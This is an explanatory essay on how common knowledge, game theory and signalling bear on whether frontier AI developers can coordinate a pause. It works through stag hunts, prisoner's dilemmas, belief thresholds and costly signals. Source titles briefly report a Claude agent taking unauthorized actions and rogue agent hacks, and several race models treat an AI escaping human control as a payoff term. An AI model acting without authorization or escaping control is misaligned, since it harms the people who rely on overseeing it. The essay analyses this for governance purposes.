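# Common knowledge and coordination in AI races: does a visible pause change what rivals expect?

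## What is common knowledge, and what has it to do with an AI race?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The term comes from philosophy and from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers and economists use the idea to explain how people manage to act together when each would act only if the others did. The idea matters in an AI race because many people at the companies building the most capable AI systems want the option of slowing down together, but each company fears slowing down alone.

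Those companies are frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete to bring the most capable model to market first, and a developer that falls behind may lose its customers to a rival. Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings in September 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how American companies and officials also fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are closing the gap.

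A pause is a temporary stop to some stage of developing frontier models. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a huge, varied dataset for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, in part through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with testing. They can then use the model internally, release it to outsiders, or both.

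A developer can stop any one of these and carry on with the rest, so a rival who hears only that a company has "paused" learns rather little. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and had halted some internal use of frontier models in its research clusters. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A developer can also withdraw a model after release. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all users' access to two models following a White House directive, as covered in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). AI Futures Project's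 *How to pace the US frontier* floats a much wider stop, under which developers would spend all their computing power on serving customers and none on training.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose an instructor, Peter, tells one student that he will be late for class. Her knowledge is private. If he tells every student separately, his lateness is mutual knowledge, meaning that they all know it, though each may think she is the only one. If somebody then announces it to the whole class, it becomes common knowledge. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001).

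Suppose two developers, A and B, use the same training method, and an outside laboratory finds a dangerous flaw in it. If the laboratory writes to A alone, A's knowledge is private. If it writes to both in confidence, the flaw is mutual knowledge, but A cannot tell whether B has heard about it and therefore has a reason to stop using the method. If the laboratory announces the flaw at a meeting that both attend, the flaw is common knowledge. A and B learn the same thing about the method from the confidential letters as they would from the meeting. Only their higher-order beliefs differ, meaning their beliefs about what the other believes, or about what the other believes of their own beliefs.

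In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis proposed an explanation of how one announcement can produce an endless series of such beliefs. He starts with a public state of affairs that must meet three conditions. Everyone must have reason to believe that it holds. It must give everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this too. And it must indicate some further fact to everyone. Lewis also assumes that the people involved share background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do.

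Suppose A publishes a notice that it has stopped a training run, and two rivals, B and C, read it. B takes the notice as a sign that the run has stopped. B can also see that the notice is public, so B has reason to believe that C has seen it. Since B expects C to reason as B does, B has reason to believe that C also believes the run has stopped. C can reason the same way about B, B can work out that C can, and each round adds a level. Lewis wrote of *reasons* to believe, which are beliefs a person could reach, so his account doesn't require anyone to think through infinitely many levels.

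The step from the notice to the stopped run is fragile. If C takes A at its word but B suspects that the run was ending anyway, only the notice is common knowledge, not the stop. Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since there is "no assurance that it will be knowledge", and what everyone has reason to believe may even be false.

The economist Robert Aumann independently arrived at a formal definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, the first knows that the second knows that the first knows it, and so on. Aumann replaced that endless list with a test that one can carry out. One lists the possible states of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that person cannot tell apart. Starting from the actual state, one moves to any state that one person cannot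 rule out, then to any state that the other person could not rule out if the previous state were the actual one, and so on. The event is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that can be reached this way.

The laboratory's confidential letters do not create common knowledge of the flaw. Even if the laboratory writes only when a flaw is real, and both developers have received a letter, A cannot rule out that B received none. Without a letter, B could not rule out that the method was sound. Two steps therefore lead from a world in which both developers know of the flaw to a world without any flaw. The meeting rules out the first step, because A saw B in the room.

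Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive separate information. If their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Mutual knowledge is not enough, so two developers who started with the same probabilities could still hold different estimates of a danger even though each knew the other's estimate.

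### Two games for two developers

Whether common knowledge matters to a race depends on what the racers want. Suppose A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause a training run or continue it. The tables below list A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for the argument.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by continuing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop:

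| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A should continue either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing. If the game is played only once, A's expectations about B don't change A's best choice. Even if A were certain that B would pause, A should still continue and get 5.

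In the stag hunt, also called an assurance game, each player prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. Its table is the same as the first, except that a developer that continues while its rival pauses gets 3 instead of 5.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, A should pause if it is confident enough that B will pause, and otherwise continue. How confident it must be depends on the payoffs. B is in the same position, so A's forecast of B has to include B's forecast of A, which includes B's view of what A expects of B. Both pausing and both continuing are equilibria, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. Two developers can remain in the worse equilibrium simply because each expects the other to stay there.

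The fear of pausing alone fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because pausing alone earns 0 in both tables. Axios called the industry's position a classic prisoner's dilemma on the ground that any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that risk doesn't settle which table is closer to the real race. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and public complaints about competitive pressure rarely cover that.

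Researchers also disagree about which game describes an AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, cites earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) because racing raises the danger of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Which game applies depends mainly on how much a developer gains by pressing on alone, after accounting for its own share of the danger it creates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium.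 When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. In between, both are possible, and a firm's expectations of its rival matter most.

The developers may also face no dilemma at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the standard names for the four payoffs: temptation for continuing alone, reward for joint restraint, punishment for joint racing, and the sucker's payoff for restraint alone. A prisoner's dilemma requires the reward to exceed the punishment. In a single round of the experiment's game, the reward is 1 and the punishment is 2, so two players who both take the unsafe option do better than two who both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as risk builds up. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68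 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair therefore does better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A developer that thinks the danger is below some such threshold does not want a joint pause, and better information about its rivals will not change that.

Both tables also leave out time. A real race lasts for years, and a developer that expects its rivals to copy whether it races or holds back may have reason to pause, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

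### Common knowledge inside the industry

People in the industry already use the term. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

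That is close to Lewis's sense of the term. Many of the signatories had presumably thought for some time that coordination might be necessary, and guessed that their counterparts elsewhere agreed. A public list with senior names from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lets each of them see what the others think, and see that the others can see it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the letter also makes it common knowledge among these companies' staff that their executives approve of favouring a slowdown.

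Still, the signatures indicate only that coordination may be needed, whereas in the stag hunt A must believe that B will pause. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the same page that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If everyone believes this, the expectation that the race will continue is also common knowledge.

When a developer publicly stops a training run, its rivals may infer more than they would from a signed letter. The pause may change what they expect of that developer and of one another, but changed expectations may not change what they do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival may fully believe the announcement and still carry on. In a stag hunt, a rival that would gladly stop may also carry on, because it doubts the pause or doubts that a third developer believes in it.

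## Would a developer stop if it expected its rivals to stop?

The heads of two frontier developers have answered this question in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would back a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

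Taken at face value, both men's answers described a stag hunt. But they risked nothing by answering, and they were asked what they would do if their rivals were certain to stop. No developer has that certainty, so each must estimate how likely its rivals are to stop and decide whether that likelihood is high enough to justify stopping too.

### The belief threshold

Take a developer and one rival, each deciding whether to pause a training run. Let *a* be the developer's payoff if both pause, *b* if it continues while the rival pauses, *c* if it pauses while the rival continues, and *d* if both continue. In a stag hunt, *a* exceeds *b* and *d* exceeds *c*. If the developer puts the chance that its rival will pause at *p*, then pausing earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and continuing earns *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Pausing is at least as good when

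*p*(*a* − *b*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*)

The left side is what the developer gains by joining a pause, weighted by the chance that there is a pause to join. The right side is what it loses by pausing alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for *p* gives the belief threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's pausing at which pausing is one's own best choice:

*p*\* = (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*))

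With *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 0 and *d* = 4, the threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of pausing should therefore carry on, even though it thinks a pause is more likely than not and would prefer that both stop. If *c* rises from 0 to 3, so that pausing alone hurts less, the threshold drops to 1/(2 + 1), or one-third, and a developer with the same forecast should stop.

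A pause is easier for a developer to join if being wrong about its rivals would do it little harm. A company that halts training can usually keep selling the models it already has, and if it can resume quickly, it loses little ground. In a worked example in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a narrow lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. Although the rival races throughout, the leader ends up with only about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed.

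*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation between developers, and each corresponds to one term in the calculation. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside raises *a*, the value of joint restraint. Low advantage reduces *b*, low exposure raises *c*, and shared downside reduces *d*. In the example above, changing any one of the four payoffs by 2 in the direction given here lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. A campaigner who can't persuade developers to trust one another can therefore try to change the payoffs instead.

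### When continuing alone pays best

If *b* exceeds *a*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no value of *p* makes a pause worthwhile when the game is played only once.

Repetition can rescue restraint. Suppose the two developers choose afresh every month, and each follows a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: pause as long as the other has paused, and after any breach continue for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the race will end before next month. Pausing for ever is worth *a*/(1 − δ). Breaking ranks earns *b* once and *d* in every later month, which is worth *b* + δ*d*/(1 − δ). Neither developer breaks ranks if

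δ ≥ (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *d*)

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where *a* = 4, *b* = 5 and *d* = 2, δ must be at least one-third, which is not very demanding. Expectations matter again because a developer's decision to pause depends on what it expects its rival to do next month. But both continuing forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the developers still have to coordinate on the better one.

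The condition assumes that each developer notices a breach within a month. If detection takes four months, a developer that cheats collects *b* four times before the punishment starts, and the required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.76. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for firms that can hide a new model until they release it. During the delay, a firm can build a lead that its rival can't erase. At intermediate levels of danger, joint pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than some limit. When the danger is high enough, it lasts however long the delay is, because each firm prefers the safe speed anyway.

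A grim trigger works only if there are later rounds in which to punish, and whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) may end the game. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military value. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose in every round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Each round carries some chance that one of them reaches AGI, and until then both earn returns on their incremental progress. If AGI is very unlikely in any given round, restraint can last as long as both countries earn more per round at the baseline pace than when both accelerate. As the chance of AGI in the next round approaches certainty, the condition for restraint approaches that of a game played once. A threat to resume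 racing is therefore weakest when the rivals believe that AGI is near, which may well be when some of them most want to pause.

### Several rivals at once

A frontier developer has more than one rival. Suppose it has four, and that pausing helps only if all four pause too, since a single holdout could take the market or cause the disaster. The developer is 90 percent confident that each rival will pause. If the four decide independently, the chance that all of them pause is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. With payoffs of 10, 8, 0 and 4, that is just short of the two-thirds needed to justify pausing, so the developer should continue even though it expects each individual rival to pause. With eight such rivals, the chance that all of them pause falls to 43 percent.

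That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals choose independently. They read the same news, and a shared public event can make their choices move together. Suppose all four rivals see a serious accident, and there is an 80 percent chance that they all find it alarming. If they do, each independently pauses with probability 0.98. Otherwise, each independently pauses with probability 0.58. Any one rival still pauses 90 percent of the time overall, so the developer's forecast for each is unchanged. But the chance that all four pause is now about 76 percent, comfortably above the threshold, because refusals are concentrated in the cases where the accident alarmed no one.

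This bunching can raise the chance that all four pause to at most 90 percent, because all four can't be more likely to pause than any one of them is. An event can also lower the individual forecasts. If a government announced a large contract for the first company to reach some capability, the announcement would coordinate the developers on racing.

The requirement that everyone pause may also be too strict. A rival two years behind the frontier can do little harm during a two-week halt in training. And rivals who can see one another stop don't have to guess simultaneously what the others will do. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that can observe one another perfectly never go beyond a certain level of danger. At that level, a firm left racing alone would rather stop than extend its lead. The second-to-last firm knows this,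 so it can stop and expect the last to follow, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, however many there are. This result depends on every stop being immediately visible and permanent, whereas a pause in training is temporary.

### Will a rival ease off or speed up?

So far a rival has had only two choices, but real developers can also train faster or slower. A pause may therefore lead a rival to slow down or speed up, even if it would never make that rival stop. In 1985 the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer named the two cases. Firms' efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one raises what the other gains from a little more effort of its own, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. A developer that pauses training therefore weakens its rival's reason to hurry if their efforts are complements and strengthens it if they are substitutes.

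A stag hunt always involves complements. With the payoffs used above, a developer gains 4 by continuing if its rival continues, and loses 2 by continuing if its rival pauses. A prisoner's dilemma may or may not involve complements, because a developer gains by continuing in both cases and only the size of the gain differs.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats rivals' progress as complementary, meaning that one firm's progress never lowers the proportional return on the other's. In one example, two firms compete for market share using a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. Under the settings plotted in the paper, firms that stay level with each other would continue for about 3.5 units of time before the danger outweighed the gain. A firm whose rival had never started would stop sooner, after about 1.9 units, but still not immediately. A developer that pauses early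 in such a race should therefore expect its rival to continue for a while, and shouldn't take this as proof that the pause had no effect.

The case for substitutes comes from older work on patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to an invention and only the first gets paid. Fudenberg and Koh cite models from the 1980s, by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole and by Harris and Vickers, in which firms watch one another's progress and laggards become discouraged. Suppose the patent is worth 100, staying in the race costs 30, and the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning. Its expected prize is 20, so it gives up. If the leader then stops work for six months and the laggard's chance rises to 40 percent, the expected prize is 40 and the laggard rejoins the race.

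Some AI race models have the same feature. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues give two states a choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built, with terrible results for both. Whether the states race depends on how bad that would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and moderate technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in a stag hunt. Above 2.16, each would pause even if the other raced.

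If one state has a lead, such that it would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses regardless of its rival once the ratio passes about 0.70. The laggard pauses only above 1.57. Between those figures the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners against a cautious leader is the laggard's best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

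However, a laggard racing to catch up doesn't necessarily mean that restraint has failed. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard races at full speed until it draws level, while the leader may pause and wait. Both then hold to the safe pace. Neither the leader nor an outside observer can tell just from seeing the laggard train hard during the pause whether it will stop on catching up or go past, and the difference matters a great deal to whether the leader should have paused.

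### When information about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known formal model of an AI race, suggests that rivals would not behave more safely if they knew more about one another. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. All the teams share one level of "enmity", which measures how much each would mind another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

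The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas, with enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2. A maximum of 2 means that capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

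A team that has no idea where it stands has a reason to be careful, because cutting a precaution makes it slightly likelier to win but adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival close behind must cut precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The smaller the gap, the more it cuts. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the conditions. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams face a 78 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 67 percent when everything is public. More teams usually mean more danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, since a larger field is then less likely to have a weak and reckless winner.

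This finding concerns knowledge of capabilities. A developer that justifies a pause by describing how powerful its unreleased model is would give its rivals that knowledge. The model does not include news that a developer has stopped, because teams choose their precautions once and nobody can halt. Later work has filled in some of the gaps. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) combines the dangers of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In that model, a state that waits can learn more about the technology before using it, so waiting has some value of its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects spending on safety, and Abraham and colleagues cite their paper among those showing that changes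 in who knows what can promote cooperation.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models how news of a stop reaches a rival. Each firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, and each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. The model gives two belief thresholds. The first applies if the firms are supposed to stop at the same moment. It has exactly the form of the *p*\* formula above, with *b* as the payoff from racing on until news arrives that the rival has stopped. The second is usually higher and applies to a firm considering stopping first in the hope that its rival will follow.

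In the numerical example, when news takes two units of time on average, a firm must be about 9 percent sure that its rival is responsive before it will join a simultaneous stop, and 17 percent sure before it will stop first. These thresholds are low because the example makes racing extremely dangerous. Below 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If news takes only 1.25 units, the threshold for stopping first falls to 13 percent, since a responsive rival will follow sooner. But the threshold for stopping together rises to 11 percent, because each firm is more tempted to keep training and check whether the other has stopped when it can find out sooner. Better monitoring can therefore undermine a plan for everyone to halt on the same day, although it helps a developer that is willing to stop first.

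### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Much of the public argument is about which game the developers, or the United States and China, are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence looked extremely unstable, because a state that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no reason for reassurance. Ash's reasons were that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while people who fear AI think building it is the same act as firing it, and that a country that has lost the race has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that holding back is too dangerous for anyone unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

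*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both and disputes the arithmetic. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that remains under control, *D* the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and *q* the chance that it escapes. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), that is negative, so continuing alone is worse than a joint pause and the game becomes a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if *D* equals *W*. If *D* is 9 times *W*, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times *W*, the threshold is 1 percent.

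The post is right that the game changes at those figures, but the change has little effect on behavior at first. In this model the belief threshold, *p*\*, is (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good and has a 10 percent chance of happening, *p*\* is 1, so a developer should pause only if it is certain that its rival will. At a 15 percent chance of doom it needs to be 63 percent sure, and at 20 percent, 44 percent sure. A developer that accepts the stag hunt but puts the danger only slightly above the crossover will therefore act almost exactly like one that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

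Abraham and colleagues find the same kind of boundary. In the single-play version of their model, accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline pace raises the chance of being first to AGI, but acceleration by either country imposes a loss on both. Suppose being first is worth 8 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises the chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, so the extra expected reward is 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss to each country is less than 2 and a stag hunt if it is more. In the stag hunt, the belief threshold is the extra expected reward divided by the loss, so a loss of 3 gives a threshold of two-thirds and a loss of 8 gives one-quarter.

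Both models assume that a second racer adds no danger. In the RAND model, everyone suffers the full harm as soon as one country accelerates, and in the LessWrong post, the chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do. A developer that expects its rivals to continue is therefore no less safe if it continues too, which is why mutual racing always remains an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two countries accelerating might be more dangerous than one. If the extra danger were large enough, a developer would do better to pause even while its rivals raced, and their expectations would no longer affect its decision.

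The models also assume that all racers are equally careful, but few developers believe they are only as careful as their rivals. Suppose a company thinks its rivals' AI has a 20 percent chance of escaping control and its own only 5 percent. If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the company would gain by continuing even if every rival stopped. If every company sees itself this way, each believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas they would all be in a stag hunt if they shared one estimate of 20 percent. Evidence that a company's own models are dangerous would change its view, but evidence that AI in general is dangerous seems to do little.

 

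The two sides disagree about the size of the prize as much as about the danger. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma must assume that the winner gains something enormous and lasting, and that the danger of racing is modest by comparison. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these assumptions conflict, because a prize that brings decisive military advantage also makes the race extremely dangerous for states that put survival first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time.

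Great danger doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, notes that standard investment theory predicts that states facing such extreme uncertainty would wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan models the race as a contest to move first, in which a side that waits loses the opportunity to the other. A developer in that position would have reason to match a rival's halt in training only if it expected the halt to last.

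## What can a rival learn from seeing a developer pause?

How long a pause lasts depends largely on why the developer stopped, and rivals have to guess the reason. They can read the announcement and perhaps notice that a new model is late, but several motives would produce the same announcement and delay.

| Why the developer may have paused | What it would probably do if its rivals paused too |
|---|---|
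| It is cautious and wants everyone to slow down | Stay stopped for as long as they do |
| An incident forced it to stop | Resume once it has fixed the fault |
| It lacks computing power, or its new model is weak | Resume when the chips arrive or the model improves |
| It wants regulation that favours it | Resume once it gets the rules, or gives up on them |
| It wants good publicity | Resume when attention moves on |

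A company can have several of these motives at once, and its executives may disagree about which matters most. But a rival that would like a joint pause mainly needs to know whether the developer is cautious, and the developer could simply say that it is.

### Why a promise to pause may tell rivals nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no resources to make and binds no one. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can be useful but does not reliably bring people to the best outcome. They ask whether a message is self-signalling, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and whether it is self-committing, meaning the speaker has a reason to do as she said once the listener believes it. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message is both, so her friend can safely believe her.

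Suppose developer A tells developer B that it will pause training next month. In a prisoner's dilemma, this promise is not credible, because A wants B to pause whether or not A intends to pause, and A gains by continuing even if B believes the promise.

In a stag hunt the promise passes only one test. The earlier payoffs were 10 for a joint pause, 8 for continuing alone, 4 for joint racing and 0 for pausing alone. If B believes A and pauses, A gets 10 by pausing and 8 by continuing, so A has a reason to keep its word. But if A has privately decided to continue because it doesn't trust B, it gets 8 if B pauses and 4 if B continues. A therefore still wants B to believe the promise, and would make it whether or not it meant to pause.

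Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes this conclusion and tests it in a laboratory. The argument assumes that A prefers B to pause even when A continues. That is usually a safe assumption in an AI race, because B's pause leaves more customers for A.

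Farrell and Rabin think the argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the two sides coordinate. They compare it to one firm telling another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A firm that planned to cheat would make the same offer, yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking this way about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think common sense supports the law.

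A's promise to pause can be credible in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause if the other does. A would plan to continue only because it doubted that B would pause. If A sees that B believes the promise, A no longer has that doubt and does better to pause. But if A would rather continue while B pauses, it will make the same promise and then break it, and B usually can't tell the difference because it can't see A's payoffs.

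### When stopping costs something

Employers face a similar problem, because every job applicant claims to be able. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how employers might learn from what applicants do instead. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the able worker, who spends 0.75, but not for the less able worker, who would have to spend 1.5. If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

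Education here is a costly signal, an act that reveals something about the actor because a different kind of actor would lose too much by doing it. A pause is therefore informative only if a developer that would not stay stopped would lose more by pausing than one that would, however large the loss is for both.

A pause may hurt an opportunistic developer more than a cautious one. The cautious developer gets time for safety work it wanted to do anyway, while the opportunist gives up a chance to pull ahead and gets little in return. Suppose either would gain 6 units by convincing its rival to stop, and each week of halted training loses the cautious developer 1 unit and the opportunist 2. The opportunist would then pause for up to three weeks, and the cautious developer for up to six. The rival can't tell from a two-week halt which kind of developer it faces, but it can infer from a four-week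 halt that the developer is cautious. This inference fails if the developer's new chips are late, because it can then stop for months and lose almost nothing.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for governments to make their signals costly. A leader can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Tying hands carries no penalty if the leader keeps the commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

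A developer that has left its chips idle for two weeks has lost that time whether or not it resumes, so the loss doesn't stop it from resuming on the fifteenth day. A public promise not to resume until certain safeguards are in place constrains the developer only if customers, staff or regulators would notice a breach and penalize the company for it.

When a developer announces a pause, though, it has not yet lost anything. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) uses the term "installment costs" for costs that fall due later, and points out that a sender who can stop paying them may need to tie its hands to make the signal credible. Quek also describes reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. A developer could create one by depositing a large sum with an outside body that returned the money only after a completed pause. In Quek's experiments,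 only reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low.

### How far should a rival's belief move?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is cautious, meaning it would stay stopped if the rival stopped too. Also suppose that a cautious developer would pause with 80 percent probability, and any other developer with 20 percent probability.

Imagine 100 such developers. Of the 30 cautious ones, 24 pause. Of the 70 others, 14 pause. So 24 of the 38 that pause are cautious, and a rival that sees a pause should raise its belief from 30 percent to 63 percent:

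(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Now suppose a serious incident has just happened, and developers of the other kinds pause with probability 0.6. Of the 70 others, 42 now pause, so only 24 of the 66 pausing developers are cautious. A pause then raises the rival's belief that the developer is cautious to only 36 percent. Even if every cautious developer paused after an incident, that belief would rise to only 42 percent.

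Rivals therefore learn much more from a pause that nobody forced. How much they learn depends on the ratio between a cautious developer's chance of pausing and that of other developers. A cautious developer is four times as likely as the others to pause without an incident, but only a third more likely to pause after one.

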